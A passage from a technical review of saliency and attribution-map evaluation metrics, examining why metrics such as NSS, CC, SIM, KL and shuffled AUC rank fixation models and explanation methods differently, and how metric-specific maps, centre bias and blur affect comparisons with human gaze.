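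Riche and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2013 on a different dataset, with 235 images and about 20 viewers. They ranked 12 fixation models by 12 metrics and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Five of the metrics had a W of 0.98: NSS, CC, SIM, AUC-Judd and "percentile", which is the average share of pixels with a lower value than the fixated one. Riche and colleagues concluded that any one of the five could replace the others.

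Some of that agreement follows from the formulas. Percentile equals AUC with every pixel treated as a negative, except in how it handles ties, and NSS is close to CC. The five metrics therefore provide fewer than five independent measurements.

The table shows where five of the models ranked on the combined group, on KL and on shuffled AUC.

| Model | Group of five metrics | KL | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
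| RARE | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AWS | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| DVA | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Torralba | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| HFT | 11 | 4 | 12 |

RARE, which members of the same lab had developed, does well on every metric. The other models' ranks depend much more on the metric. HFT is fourth on KL and last on shuffled AUC, while Torralba's model is last on KL and fifth on shuffled AUC. Riche and colleagues recommended reporting one metric from the group together with KL and shuffled AUC. They also warned that ranks alone cannot show whether two models differ significantly.

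They said KL's ranking differed because KL ignores where things are in the image and compares only the maps' statistical distributions. But the formula they give compares the maps pixel by pixel. CC and SIM ignore the arrangement of pixels in the same way, since rearranging both maps' pixels identically would leave either score unchanged. Bylinskii and colleagues' explanation is more convincing: KL assumes that a map has no inappropriate zeros, shuffled AUC assumes that it has no built-in centre bias, and many models met neither assumption.

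### Which metric matches human judgement

Another way to choose between metrics is to ask people which of two maps looks more like the human fixation map and check which metric's scores match their choices. Two teams with some members in common did this and reached different conclusions.

In the first study, published in 2015, 22 people compared maps shown in a rainbow colour scale. According to Bylinskii and colleagues, the ranking of models based on the participants' answers was closest to the rankings produced by NSS, CC and SIM and furthest from those produced by KL and EMD.

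*Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* describes the second experiment, in which 16 people each answered 8,400 questions about maps for 400 images. This time the participants also saw the original photograph, and the maps were grey and histogram-equalised. Equalising spreads a map's values evenly from dark to light, which makes small values visible. At least 10 of the 16 participants gave the same answer to 79.5% of the questions.

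Shuffled AUC now matched people best, at 72.8%, and KL worst, at 42.9%, where guessing would give 50%. On a test set of 50 images, the three metrics that had done best in 2015 were not much better than guessing: 57.9% for NSS, 55.9% for CC and 50.9% for SIM.

The change of display probably explains part of this. Equalising keeps the order of a map's values but hides how much they differ, and those differences affect NSS, CC and SIM. It cannot explain all of it, because AUC depends only on order and still matched just 56.5% of the judgements on the test set. One of the seven models in the experiment showed the average fixation map for every image, and participants usually preferred the alternative. Shuffled AUC scores such a map near chance, whereas ordinary AUC gives it a higher score, so including this model would have favoured shuffled AUC.

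The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the participants' choices, and it matched 88.8% of their judgements on the test set. Such a metric measures how similar two pictures look. Bylinskii and colleagues object that people judge mainly by the brightest areas, even though very small values can matter a great deal when a map represents probabilities.

Bylinskii and colleagues also describe a test by Emami and Hoberock that does not depend on appearance. They divided the observers into two groups and looked for the metric that best separated one group's fixation map from a random map, using the other group as the reference. NSS and CC did best and KL did worst. But a metric that separates human fixation maps from random ones well may not be good at separating two competent models.

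### Zeros, centre bias, blur and scale

Bylinskii and colleagues report that the metrics agree much more closely once models are adjusted for centre bias, blur and scale. These three properties, along with zero values, explain most of the reversals.

Zeros affect KL and information gain the most. On the CAT2000 leaderboard of the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark, a 2011 model by Tavakoli, Rahtu and Heikkilä is tenth of 29 models on NSS but last on KL, with a score of 2.52. Near-zero values where people looked would produce this pattern, although the leaderboard does not give the cause.

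Centre bias causes disagreement mainly between shuffled AUC, which penalises it, and metrics such as AUC, NSS and CC, which reward it. Early fixation models often had no centre bias, while later ones learned it from eye-tracking data, so the result of comparing old and new models could depend largely on centre bias.

Blur affects metrics that use a fixation map as their reference. In an experiment with artificial maps, Bylinskii and colleagues put the predicted peak in the right place and varied only its width. SIM reached its maximum only when the width matched the reference, and it fell more sharply than the other metrics when the widths differed.

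Changing the blur of the human map has a similar effect. An archived version of the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *Leaderboard CAT2000*, from before the blur was corrected in 2023, lists the model SUN with a CC of 0.290, a SIM of 0.398 and a KL of 2.34. After the correction, the scores for the same maps are 0.316, 0.439 and 2.20. SUN's AUC, shuffled AUC and NSS did not change.

Scale means how a map's values are spread between its lowest and highest points. Squaring every value in a positive map leaves AUC unchanged but makes the peaks more prominent, which can change the score on any metric that uses the values themselves. Until September 2014, the original MIT benchmark gave every submitted map the same distribution of values before scoring it. This raised some models' scores and lowered others, so the organisers stopped doing it and left such adjustments to submitters.

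Bylinskii and colleagues advise choosing a metric that suits the maps and their purpose. They recommend KL or information gain for maps meant as probabilities, and NSS or CC for other maps. Purpose matters because someone searching for objects may want to penalise every miss, while someone cropping photographs needs to know how much more important one region is than another.

### The 2015 attempt with log densities

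In 2015, Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge instead kept all the metrics and tried to remove incidental differences between the models. They converted each model's output into a probability density, which gives every pixel a probability of receiving the next fixation, and adjusted its scale, centre bias and blur to maximise information gain. They then computed AUC, shuffled AUC and NSS on the logarithm of this density.

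This removed much of the disagreement, but in 2018 Kümmerer and colleagues themselves explained that it was not enough, because anyone using the method needs access to every model in the comparison and has to adjust each one. They therefore cannot include a model known only from its published scores.

The logarithm is also the wrong map for most metrics. Taking the logarithm doesn't change AUC, because it keeps the values in the same order. But it flattens the peaks and exaggerates differences among very low values, which can lower NSS. In the five-cell example, the human density has an NSS of 0.88, and its logarithm has an NSS of 0.85.

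The metrics still disagreed about the order of the two best models in the comparison. DeepGaze II ranked above SalGAN on AUC, shuffled AUC and information gain, but below it on NSS, CC and KL.

### Deriving the best map for each metric

Kümmerer and colleagues (2018) resolved the disagreement between metrics by separating a model from its map. The model is a probability density over fixations, and the map is the prediction that should score best on a particular metric if that density is correct, so one model can have several maps.

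The best map for a metric is the one that would have the highest average score over many sets of fixations drawn from the model's density. Finding it requires no human data. In the derivations below, pᵢ is the model's probability for pixel i, and qᵢ is the submitted map's value at that pixel.

AUC is equivalent to guessing which of two pixels, i and j, is the fixation and which is the negative. Suppose fixations fall on pixel i with probability pᵢ and negatives with probability nᵢ. The probability that i is the fixation and j the negative is then pᵢ × nⱼ, and the probability of the reverse is pⱼ × nᵢ, so the better guess is the pixel with the larger value of p/n. For ordinary AUC, n is the same everywhere, so the best map is p or any map that ranks the pixels in the same order. For shuffled AUC, n is the centre bias, so the best map is p divided by the centre bias.

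For NSS, the expected score of a standardised map is:

expected NSS = Σ pᵢ × qᵢ

Among standardised maps, this sum is largest when q increases linearly with p, so the best map is the density itself.

For information gain, the expected score is:

expected IG = Σ pᵢ × (log₂ qᵢ − log₂ cᵢ)

The baseline c does not depend on the submitted map, so only the sum of pᵢ × log₂ qᵢ matters. That sum is largest when q equals p, so the best map is again the density. Any other q lowers the sum by the KL divergence between p and q, which is never negative.

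KL uses a blurred fixation map as its reference, which changes the best map to submit. If eᵢ is the reference's value at pixel i, the part of the expected KL that depends on the submitted map q is −Σ (average of eᵢ) × ln qᵢ. By the same argument as for information gain, the best q is the average reference map. Averaged over many sets of fixations, this is the fixation density blurred by the same amount as the reference.

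The best map for CC is the average of the reference maps after each has been standardised. This differs slightly from the blurred density, because standardising gives more weight to reference maps with a smaller spread. Kümmerer and colleagues tested the difference on 100,000 simulated sets of fixations and found it was tiny, so they use the blurred density for CC as well.

SIM depends on absolute differences between the map and the reference. The median of a set of numbers minimises the average absolute difference from them, whereas the mean minimises the average squared difference. With few fixations per image, most pixels are close to zero in most reference maps, so their medians are close to zero and the best map leaves large areas empty. Its values must also add up to one, so the pixels can't be set independently, and in general there is no formula for the solution. Kümmerer and colleagues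 start from the blurred density and improve it in small steps, using simulated sets of 100 fixations.

The five-cell example shows how much the metrics' results can differ. For the metrics that need blurring, half of each fixation's weight stays in its cell and a quarter goes to each neighbour. A cell at the end of the row has only one neighbour, so three quarters of the weight stays there.

| Metric | Best map | Values in the five cells |
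|---|---|---|
| AUC | the density, or any map with the same order | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Shuffled AUC | the density divided by the centre bias | 5, 1.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |
| NSS and information gain | the density | 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 |
| CC (approximately) and KL | the blurred density | 0.45, 0.30, 0.14, 0.06, 0.05 |
| SIM, with one fixation per image | found by numerical search | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 |

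With one fixation per image, the map in the last row has an expected SIM of 0.68, compared with 0.62 for the blurred density. Its expected KL is infinite because it contains three zeros. A researcher who must submit one map for both metrics will score below the optimum on at least one of them, even knowing exactly where people look.

The map that scores best on SIM also depends on the number of fixations. In one of Kümmerer and colleagues' simulations, a map designed for one fixation per image scored 0.094 when the test used one fixation, compared with 0.078 for the blurred density. With 1,000 fixations, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.92 for the blurred density. Different maps could therefore score best on two datasets just because the datasets had different numbers of viewers.

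### Testing the maps

Kümmerer and colleagues first tested the derivations on an invented fixation density, so they knew the right answer. They drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it and scored the five types of map on seven metrics. Each type scored best on the metrics it had been derived for and no others.

Some of the penalties were large. The AUC map, which spreads its values evenly, scored 1.37 on NSS, compared with 2.02 for the blurred density. The SIM map scored 0.828 on SIM, only slightly above the blurred density's 0.824, but its KL was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for the blurred density.

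They then tested six real models on MIT1003, a set of 1,003 images viewed by 15 people. The models were AIM, BMS, eDN, OpenSALICON, SalGAN and DeepGaze II. On the original maps, the models' ranking depended on the metric. With the right map for each metric, DeepGaze II came first on all seven metrics, followed by SalGAN and OpenSALICON, while AIM was always last.

Kümmerer and colleagues say the rankings agree completely, but in their figures eDN is ahead of BMS on six metrics and behind it on SIM (0.5717 to 0.5721). A gap that small has little practical meaning.

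The reversal between SalGAN and DeepGaze II shows the method's effect. In this table, each unblurred density comes from the same model as the corresponding map made for the metric.

| Metric | Map | SalGAN | DeepGaze II |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | density | 0.749 | 0.733 |
| CC | blurred density | 0.765 | 0.807 |
| KL (lower is better) | density | 0.483 | 0.489 |
| KL (lower is better) | blurred density | 0.463 | 0.386 |
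| SIM | density | 0.644 | 0.634 |
| SIM | map made for SIM | 0.655 | 0.685 |

SalGAN outperforms DeepGaze II on all three metrics with unblurred densities, but DeepGaze II outperforms SalGAN on all three, and by larger margins, with the appropriate maps. The models themselves are the same in both comparisons. DeepGaze II gains more from blurring, probably because its density has sharper peaks.

Maps made for different metrics also look very different. Kümmerer and colleagues found that two models' maps for the same metric looked more alike than one model's maps for different metrics. Comparing maps side by side, as many papers do, can therefore mislead unless all the maps were made for the same metric.

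### Where the method can fail

The derivations guarantee the best score only if the model's density is correct. If it is wrong, a map made for another metric can score higher. For example, AIM's NSS on MIT1003 was 1.50 with its density and 1.52 with the blurred version, because blurring happened to improve its predictions.

For the same reason, two imperfect models may not rank in the same order on every metric. The true density would score best on all of them, but one model may be better at predicting the main peaks and another at predicting the background. On CAT2000, for example, the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's centre-bias baseline, which ignores the image, beats DeepGaze II on NSS by 2.09 to 1.96 but loses to it on the six other metrics, even though the benchmark derives a separate map for each metric from both models. The agreement on MIT1003 was therefore found for six particular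 models and may not hold for others.

Older models produce maps that don't define a probability, so they have to be converted before the method can be used. Kümmerer and colleagues applied an order-preserving function to each model's values, multiplied the result by a fitted centre bias and divided by the total. They chose the function and the centre bias to fit the MIT1003 fixations as well as possible, then compared the models on the same images. Reusing the images has only a limited effect, because there are a thousand of them and only a few dozen parameters, but the scores describe the models after this conversion.

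DeepGaze II was the only one of the six models that needed no conversion, and all three researchers had helped to build it. The scores do not suggest that this decided the result, since DeepGaze II leads by a clear margin on most metrics, but an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

Attribution maps would need converting as well, and part of any improvement in human-likeness would then come from the fitted curve and centre bias.

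Training a model directly on one metric might also give it a higher score than this method. Kümmerer and colleagues expect any such gain to be small and to come with lower scores on other metrics, a problem that also arises for explanations optimised for one faithfulness metric. They derived no map for EMD, which the current benchmark does not include.

### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

*Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (Borji, 2018) reports that the original MIT benchmark ranked models by AUC, with a planned switch to NSS. SALICON, the other main benchmark, used shuffled AUC. A model's rank could therefore depend on which benchmark its developers chose.

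The MIT/Tübingen benchmark now lets readers sort models by any of seven metrics. Kümmerer and colleagues explain that developers can submit either a density or an ordinary map. The program derives the best map for each metric from a density, as in the 2018 paper, but scores an ordinary map as submitted. Developers have to submit a density as its logarithm in a numerical format, because image files cannot store the values accurately.

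The leaderboard therefore mixes the two approaches, and a model can score higher on some metrics only because its developers submitted it as a density. Score differences between the two kinds of entry may partly reflect the submission format.

The strongest recent results come from *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025), whose model combines features from two large image networks with a few settings for each dataset, such as blur and centre bias. It comes first on all seven metrics on each of the benchmark's three datasets: MIT300, CAT2000 and COCO-Freeview. These are some of the MIT300 scores:

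| Model | AUC | NSS | CC | SIM | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 0.894 | 2.74 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| DeepGaze IIE | 0.883 | 2.53 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Clueify | 0.881 | 1.49 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| EML-NET | 0.876 | 2.49 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

DeepGaze IIE, the previous leader, is second on all seven metrics, so the order of the top two models does not depend on the metric. The order of the models below them still varies. Clueify is third on AUC but last on NSS, CC, SIM and KL, apparently because it ranks the pixels well but scales their values badly. EML-NET is third on NSS and second from last on KL. Both models are scored on ordinary maps, which the program does not adapt to each metric.

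When two densities score close together, their ranking can still change from one metric to another. On CAT2000, a version of the 2025 model not trained on that dataset beat DeepGaze IIE on six metrics but lost on CC, by 0.8176 to 0.8189.

In March 2026, the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark did not yet list the 2025 model on its CAT2000 leaderboard. DeepGaze IIE was first there on five metrics. UNISAL led on shuffled AUC by 0.6684 to 0.6677, and an unpublished model called Ani led on SIM by 0.7064 to 0.7060. Ani was also second on AUC but only eighteenth on shuffled AUC, behind several models more than ten years older. Its developers had submitted ordinary maps, and the program divides out centre bias for shuffled AUC only when a model is submitted as a density.

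## Scoring explanations against human gaze and annotations

The method that reconciled the fixation metrics starts from a model's fixation probability for each pixel. Attribution maps don't contain these probabilities, so researchers usually score the raw maps against gaze. The score then depends on centre bias, blur and empty regions as well as on what the map highlights.

### Two networks that change places on chest X-rays

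In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used 91 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read while dictating a report. They trained two kinds of network to assign 14 diagnostic labels. One kind had attention gates, which multiply the network's internal feature maps by a learned mask so that some areas count for more. Both kinds classified X-rays about equally well.

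Grad-CAM produces one map per label, so the researchers averaged the 14 maps. They compared the result with the average fixation map of four radiologists, and repeated this for every group of four. They compared the remaining radiologist's fixation map with the same average to set a human ceiling, and used a filled outline of the lungs as a low baseline.

The lung outline scored 0.637 on Pearson correlation, and the remaining radiologist scored 0.632. Radiologists look around the lungs in every chest X-ray, and chest X-rays look much alike, so a shape with no information about disease can score as well as a radiologist.

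The researchers then corrected for centre bias. They aligned the lungs and heart across all the X-rays, averaged the fixation maps, and fitted this average to each image. Their shuffled correlation is:

shuffled correlation = r(map, gaze on this image) − r(map, average gaze on all images)

Here r is Pearson correlation. The score can range from −2 to 2, and a map unrelated to either kind of gaze scores 0. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues report the first and last columns of this table, and the middle column follows from them.

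| Map | Correlation with gaze on this image | Correlation with average gaze | Shuffled correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.028 |
| Lung outline | 0.637 | 0.824 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, network without gates | 0.437 | 0.504 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with gates | 0.343 | 0.314 | 0.029 |

A network's maps appear less human-like with attention gates when scored by plain correlation, but more human-like when scored by shuffled correlation. The usual pattern of gaze contributes more to the plain correlation score of the network without gates, and shuffled correlation subtracts that contribution. The 95% confidence intervals of the two networks do not overlap on either metric, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

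Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also conclude that explanation maps can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze is, because the two scores are nearly equal (0.029 and 0.028). This result is weaker than the reversal, because a map unrelated to gaze scores 0 and the radiologists therefore agreed with each other barely more than chance. On the 17 normal X-rays the radiologists scored −0.056, so each one's gaze resembled the average pattern more than it resembled colleagues' gaze on the same image. On shuffled AUC the radiologists scored clearly higher than the networks, with 0.558 against 0.529 for the network with gates and 0.522 for the network without. The two networks' intervals overlap on that metric.

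The apparent tie with the radiologists also depends on correcting by subtraction. Partial correlation is another way to discount centre bias:

partial r = (r_mg − r_mc × r_gc) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_gc²))

The letters stand for the map (m), gaze on this image (g) and centre bias (c). Suppose r_gc, the correlation between the four radiologists' gaze and the average gaze, is 0.7. With the averages from the table, the formula gives roughly 0.37 for another radiologist, 0.18 for the network with gates and 0.14 for the network without. The order of the two networks stays reversed, but the radiologist again scores far higher than both. Subtraction removes most of a radiologist's score because their gaze correlates strongly with both references.

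*VISTA* (Harshit and Tasdizen, 2024) recorded people's gaze while they described pictures, and compared it with maps from models that link images and text. It did not correct for centre bias, because visual inspection of the data showed none. ALBEF beats BLIP-Large on correlation (0.19 to 0.17) but loses on AUC (0.57 to 0.60). Only one person viewed each image, so these low scores can't be compared with the level of agreement between people.

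### High overlap with no correlation

In Stefani and colleagues' X-ray results, the Vision Mamba classifier came first on Jensen–Shannon similarity with 0.82 but had a Pearson correlation of −0.01. It also came first on a third metric, chi-square similarity, with 0.87:

chi-square similarity = 1 − Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)² / (Pᵢ + Qᵢ), summed over all pixels i

P is the attribution map and Q is the fixation map, each scaled to sum to one. The score is 1 for identical maps and −1 for maps with no overlap.

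A nearly flat map can score high on chi-square and Jensen–Shannon similarity while having almost no correlation with gaze. Suppose a radiologist's gaze divides among five areas in the proportions 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. A uniform map gives each area 0.20. Its chi-square similarity is 0.88 and its Jensen–Shannon similarity is 0.96, because it differs from the gaze proportions by no more than 0.15 in any area. Its correlation is 0. Small variations in the map that are unrelated to gaze would hardly change any of the three scores.

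Stefani and colleagues, by contrast, describe Mamba's X-ray maps as highly localised, but the scores suggest that the maps are spread out. Chi-square similarity falls by the share of gaze that lands where a map is zero, so on average at most 13% of the radiologist's gaze can have fallen on empty parts of Mamba's maps. A map with a few sharp peaks could stay within that limit only if the gaze had the same peaks, which would have made the correlation high.

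The reported Jensen–Shannon scores also do not fit the paper's formula. When chi-square similarity is 0.87, the formula gives at least 0.94 for any two maps, but the paper reports 0.82. The scores would fit a program that subtracts the square root of the divergence, in nats, from 1. Calculated that way, the uniform map in the example scores 0.83, almost exactly Mamba's result.

The disagreement is confined to the X-rays. Stefani and colleagues scored the same six combinations of classifier and attribution method on photographs of birds and faces. Jensen–Shannon similarity and Pearson correlation order 14 of the 15 pairs the same way for birds and all 15 for faces. Mamba comes last on both metrics for both kinds of photograph. People looking at a bird or a face probably concentrate on a small area, so a map must highlight that area to score well on either metric. Radiologists search much of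 the chest, so a map that covers the whole image overlaps with where they look.

Metrics can also contradict each other because of a fault in the data. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) compared seven explanation methods for vision transformers on two datasets. One of them, SALICON, records people's mouse movements over blurred pictures as a substitute for gaze. On 1,000 SALICON images, the AttnLRP method tied for first place on SIM and came second on Pearson correlation (0.67), but it came last on AUC (0.49) and NSS (−0.05), both slightly worse than chance.

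The expected NSS is the correlation multiplied by a positive number, provided that the recorded points and the blurred map come from the same people looking at the same image. A correlation of 0.67 should therefore not come with a negative NSS. Ayyar and colleagues suggest that AUC and NSS are low on SALICON because its images contain several objects, but this relationship holds however many objects there are. A mismatch between the recorded points and the images, such as wrongly scaled coordinates, seems more likely than a real difference in what the metrics measure. Ayyar and colleagues' method, RFEM-Class, comes first or ties for first on all four metrics in both datasets, so their main conclusion does not depend on which of these metrics is used.

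### Caption models that keep their order

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* reports a conclusion about human-likeness that holds across several metrics. The researchers trained four captioning models, each combining an encoder, which turns the picture into features, with a decoder, which writes the words. The encoder was either a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT). The decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from word to word.

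Each decoder spreads its attention over a 14 × 14 grid of patches as it writes each word, and averaging over all the words gives one map per picture. The researchers compared these maps with the gaze of 49 people looking at the same 200 photographs. In the Describe task, 22 of them described the whole scene. The other 27 did the Social task, in which they said what someone in the picture was paying attention to.

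Measured by Spearman correlation, the models with LSTM decoders reached 81–89% of the human ceiling, and those with transformer decoders reached 47–74%. The researchers repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation, SIM, NSS, AUC and shuffled AUC. Each LSTM model beat the transformer model with the same encoder on every metric in both tasks. Blurring each model's maps by the amount that worked best for that model did not change the order.

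The LSTM maps nevertheless look very different from human fixation maps, because they spread attention almost evenly across the image's 196 patches. Entropy measures this spread on a scale from 0 (all attention on one patch) to 1 (equal attention on every patch). Human fixation maps scored 0.55 in the Social task and 0.62 in the Describe task, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 18 and 26 patches. The LSTM maps scored 0.999, equivalent to 195 patches, and the transformer maps scored 0.86–0.95.

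At an entropy of 0.999, the patches' weights differ by only about 10%. Spearman correlation, AUC and shuffled AUC use only the order of the values, and Pearson correlation and NSS standardise the map, so none of these five scores reflects how small the differences are. SIM is sensitive to flatness, but a flat map can still score higher than a sharper one with peaks in the wrong places. KL and information gain, which the researchers did not use, would give the LSTM maps much the same scores as uniform maps.

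The six metrics therefore support the conclusion that LSTM decoders better match where people look, but not the general claim that these decoders attend as people do. The researchers add that a diffuse map may have an advantage because people explore a new picture before deciding what to say, whereas a model processes all the patches at once.

Removing centre bias is a stricter test of the conclusion. The table gives each Spearman correlation as a percentage of the human ceiling, before and after the researchers used partial correlation to control for the average fixation map of the other images. Molmo, a model trained by other developers, has about 7 billion parameters.

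| Map | Social | Social, centre bias removed | Describe | Describe, centre bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and LSTM | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| ViT and LSTM | 81% | 66% | 83% | 63% |
| CNN and transformer | 74% | 54% | 61% | 48% |
| ViT and transformer | 57% | 52% | 48% | 36% |
| Molmo | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Average fixation map | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Outlines of the people in the picture | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

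After the correction, the LSTM models still score higher than the transformer models with the same encoder in all four comparisons, although the gap between the two CNN models in the Describe task is no longer statistically significant. The conclusion about encoders is less secure. With an LSTM decoder in the Describe task, the CNN scores higher than the ViT before the correction (89% to 83%) but lower after it (54% to 63%).

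Removing centre bias also changes the comparison with Molmo. The researchers describe their best model, which has about 63 million parameters, as comparable to Molmo, which has several billion. Without centre bias, Molmo leads by 10 percentage points in one task and 35 in the other. In the Describe task, the average fixation map of the other images scores higher than all four trained models, even though it ignores the picture being scored. A high percentage of the ceiling in that task is therefore weak evidence that a model found what was important in a particular picture.

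### Do more accurate models look less human?

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) reported in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* that image classifiers had become less human-like as they became more accurate. They compared the classifiers mainly with data from ClickMe, a game in which a person marks the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object, and a network classifies the object from those parts alone. The human map gives the probability that players clicked each pixel, so it records what people believe is important, which may differ from where they look.

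Fel and colleagues made gradient maps for 84 networks and compared them with the click maps using Spearman correlation. They divided each result by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps from two halves of the players. DenseNet-121 matched best, at 38% of human agreement. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

The scores are low for every network. As a control, Fel and colleagues used the average of all the click maps, which is the same for every image and highest near the centre. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher than this control. Differences among the other 42 may depend more on how far their gradients spread from the centre than on which features they use.

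Rank correlation may also distort the scores. It gives the order of two unimportant background pixels as much weight as the order of two important ones, and raw gradients are noisy. If newer designs have noisier gradients, their scores would fall even if they relied on the same parts of the object. But Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off in a smaller set of click maps and in an experiment in which 199 people classified pictures with only some of the important pixels showing. The experiment is the stronger evidence here because it tests how people and networks use features without comparing two maps.

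*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) repeated the comparison on hundreds of newer networks, using smoothed gradients. Alignment with ClickMe again rose with accuracy, peaked and then fell. The peak moved from DenseNet-121 to a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Such training is known to produce cleaner gradient maps, so the position of the peak may partly reflect the explanation method.

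Linsley and colleagues found a similar decline when they used networks to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. On one benchmark, predictions stopped improving once networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. This calculation doesn't use attribution maps, so a flaw in map metrics cannot explain the result. However, the retest is not independent, because it comes from the same laboratory, uses the same click data and again uses a correlation as the score.

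Stefani and colleagues' X-ray results are a small test with different data and metrics. This table lists their four classifiers in order of accuracy, with Grad-CAM as the explanation method for ResNet-50.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon similarity | Chi-square similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Mamba | 63.6% | 0.82 | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| Vision transformer (frozen) | 73.8% | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
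| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Vision transformer | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Human-likeness falls steadily as accuracy rises on both overlap metrics, but on Pearson correlation the two more accurate classifiers are the more human-like. Stefani and colleagues conclude from the two vision transformers that accuracy and alignment need not rise together, yet Pearson correlation ranks those two in the same order as accuracy does. Four classifiers and one radiologist are too few to settle the general question, and using Score-CAM for ResNet-50 would break the pattern, because the model then scores 0.74 on Jensen–Shannon similarity. Still, the example shows that the choice of metric can determine which side of the dispute a dataset appears to support.

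Even if the decline is real, greater accuracy does not have to make models less human-like. Fel and colleagues trained four networks to match the click maps while learning to classify, which made them more accurate and better aligned than their ordinary versions. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, a vision transformer trained further on SALICON maps improved on Pearson correlation, NSS, AUC, KL and SIM, with no measurable loss of accuracy. A control model trained on the same maps, shuffled across images, did worse on all five metrics.

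That improvement does not depend on the metric, but the tuned model's attention is still far from matching human gaze. Tuning made the attention more concentrated, lowering its entropy by 0.043 bits, about a tenth of the difference between the original model and people. The same procedure failed on a ResNet-50, whose correlation with gaze fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

### Masks and thresholds

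Many annotations are masks, which mark each pixel as inside or outside a relevant region. An annotator may draw the mask, or a program may build it from clicks. Three simple metrics compare an attribution map with a mask:

- The overlap ratio first applies a threshold to the map. It then divides the area that the map and the mask share by the total area that either of them covers.
- Coverage is the share of the map's weight that falls inside the mask.
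- The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest point is inside the mask, and reports the percentage of hits over many images.

An example with ten cells in a row shows how much the scores depend on the settings. A peaked map has the values 0.01, 0.01, 0.10, 0.50, 0.09, 0.01, 0.01, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.01. A broad map has the values 0.02, 0.10, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.23, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. One annotator draws a tight mask over cells 3 to 5, and another draws a loose mask over cells 2 to 6.

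| Metric | Peaked map, tight mask | Broad map, tight mask | Peaked map, loose mask | Broad map, loose mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | hit | hit |
| Coverage | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Overlap ratio, highest cell only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Overlap ratio, three highest cells | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

With the tight mask, the peaked map does better on the pointing game and coverage. It also has the better overlap ratio if the threshold keeps only one cell, but the broad map has the better ratio if the threshold keeps three. With the loose mask, the broad map has better coverage, although neither map has changed. The pointing game uses only the highest-valued cell of each map, so a small change in the top values can turn a miss into a hit. A large mask also makes hits easy because a random point lands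 inside a mask that covers 40% of the image 40% of the time.

In *AI-Generated Images*, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect AI-generated pictures and applied 16 explanation methods to them. In a survey covering 52 AI-generated pictures, they also asked 100 people to click on one or two places that looked artificial. They made masks from the clicks by drawing a circle around each one, adding the circles together and using an exponent to sharpen or soften the result. They then compared the masks with the explanation maps using cosine similarity, which resembles Pearson correlation but does not subtract the average from each map first.

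Both the radius of the circle and the exponent affected which explanation method scored best. The ten-cell example suggests that the advantage shifts from methods that produce sharp maps to those that produce smoother maps as the circle gets larger. When the mask contains only the fourth cell, the peaked map has a cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.46 for the broad map, but the broad map scores higher with both of the wider masks.

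Poletti and colleagues chose a radius of 8.8% of the image size and an exponent of 3 because these values favoured individual methods least. This avoids picking a setting to suit a preferred method, but it does not make the mask more accurate, because the right radius depends on how large an area people had in mind when they clicked. That area would be much smaller for a deformed finger than for an implausible sky.

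*Gaze-VLM* (2025) applies a threshold to the model's attention. The researchers trained a vision-language model for first-person video to keep its attention close to recorded gaze. They then measured what share of the ten image patches with the most attention fell within the human gaze distribution, which was 42% for the original model and 68% for the trained one. Both figures depend on the number of patches and on the level at which a blurred gaze map stops counting as gaze. If the gaze region covered 40% of each frame, random patches would score about 40%, so the original model's 42% is hard to interpret without a chance baseline.

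### Words and reading time

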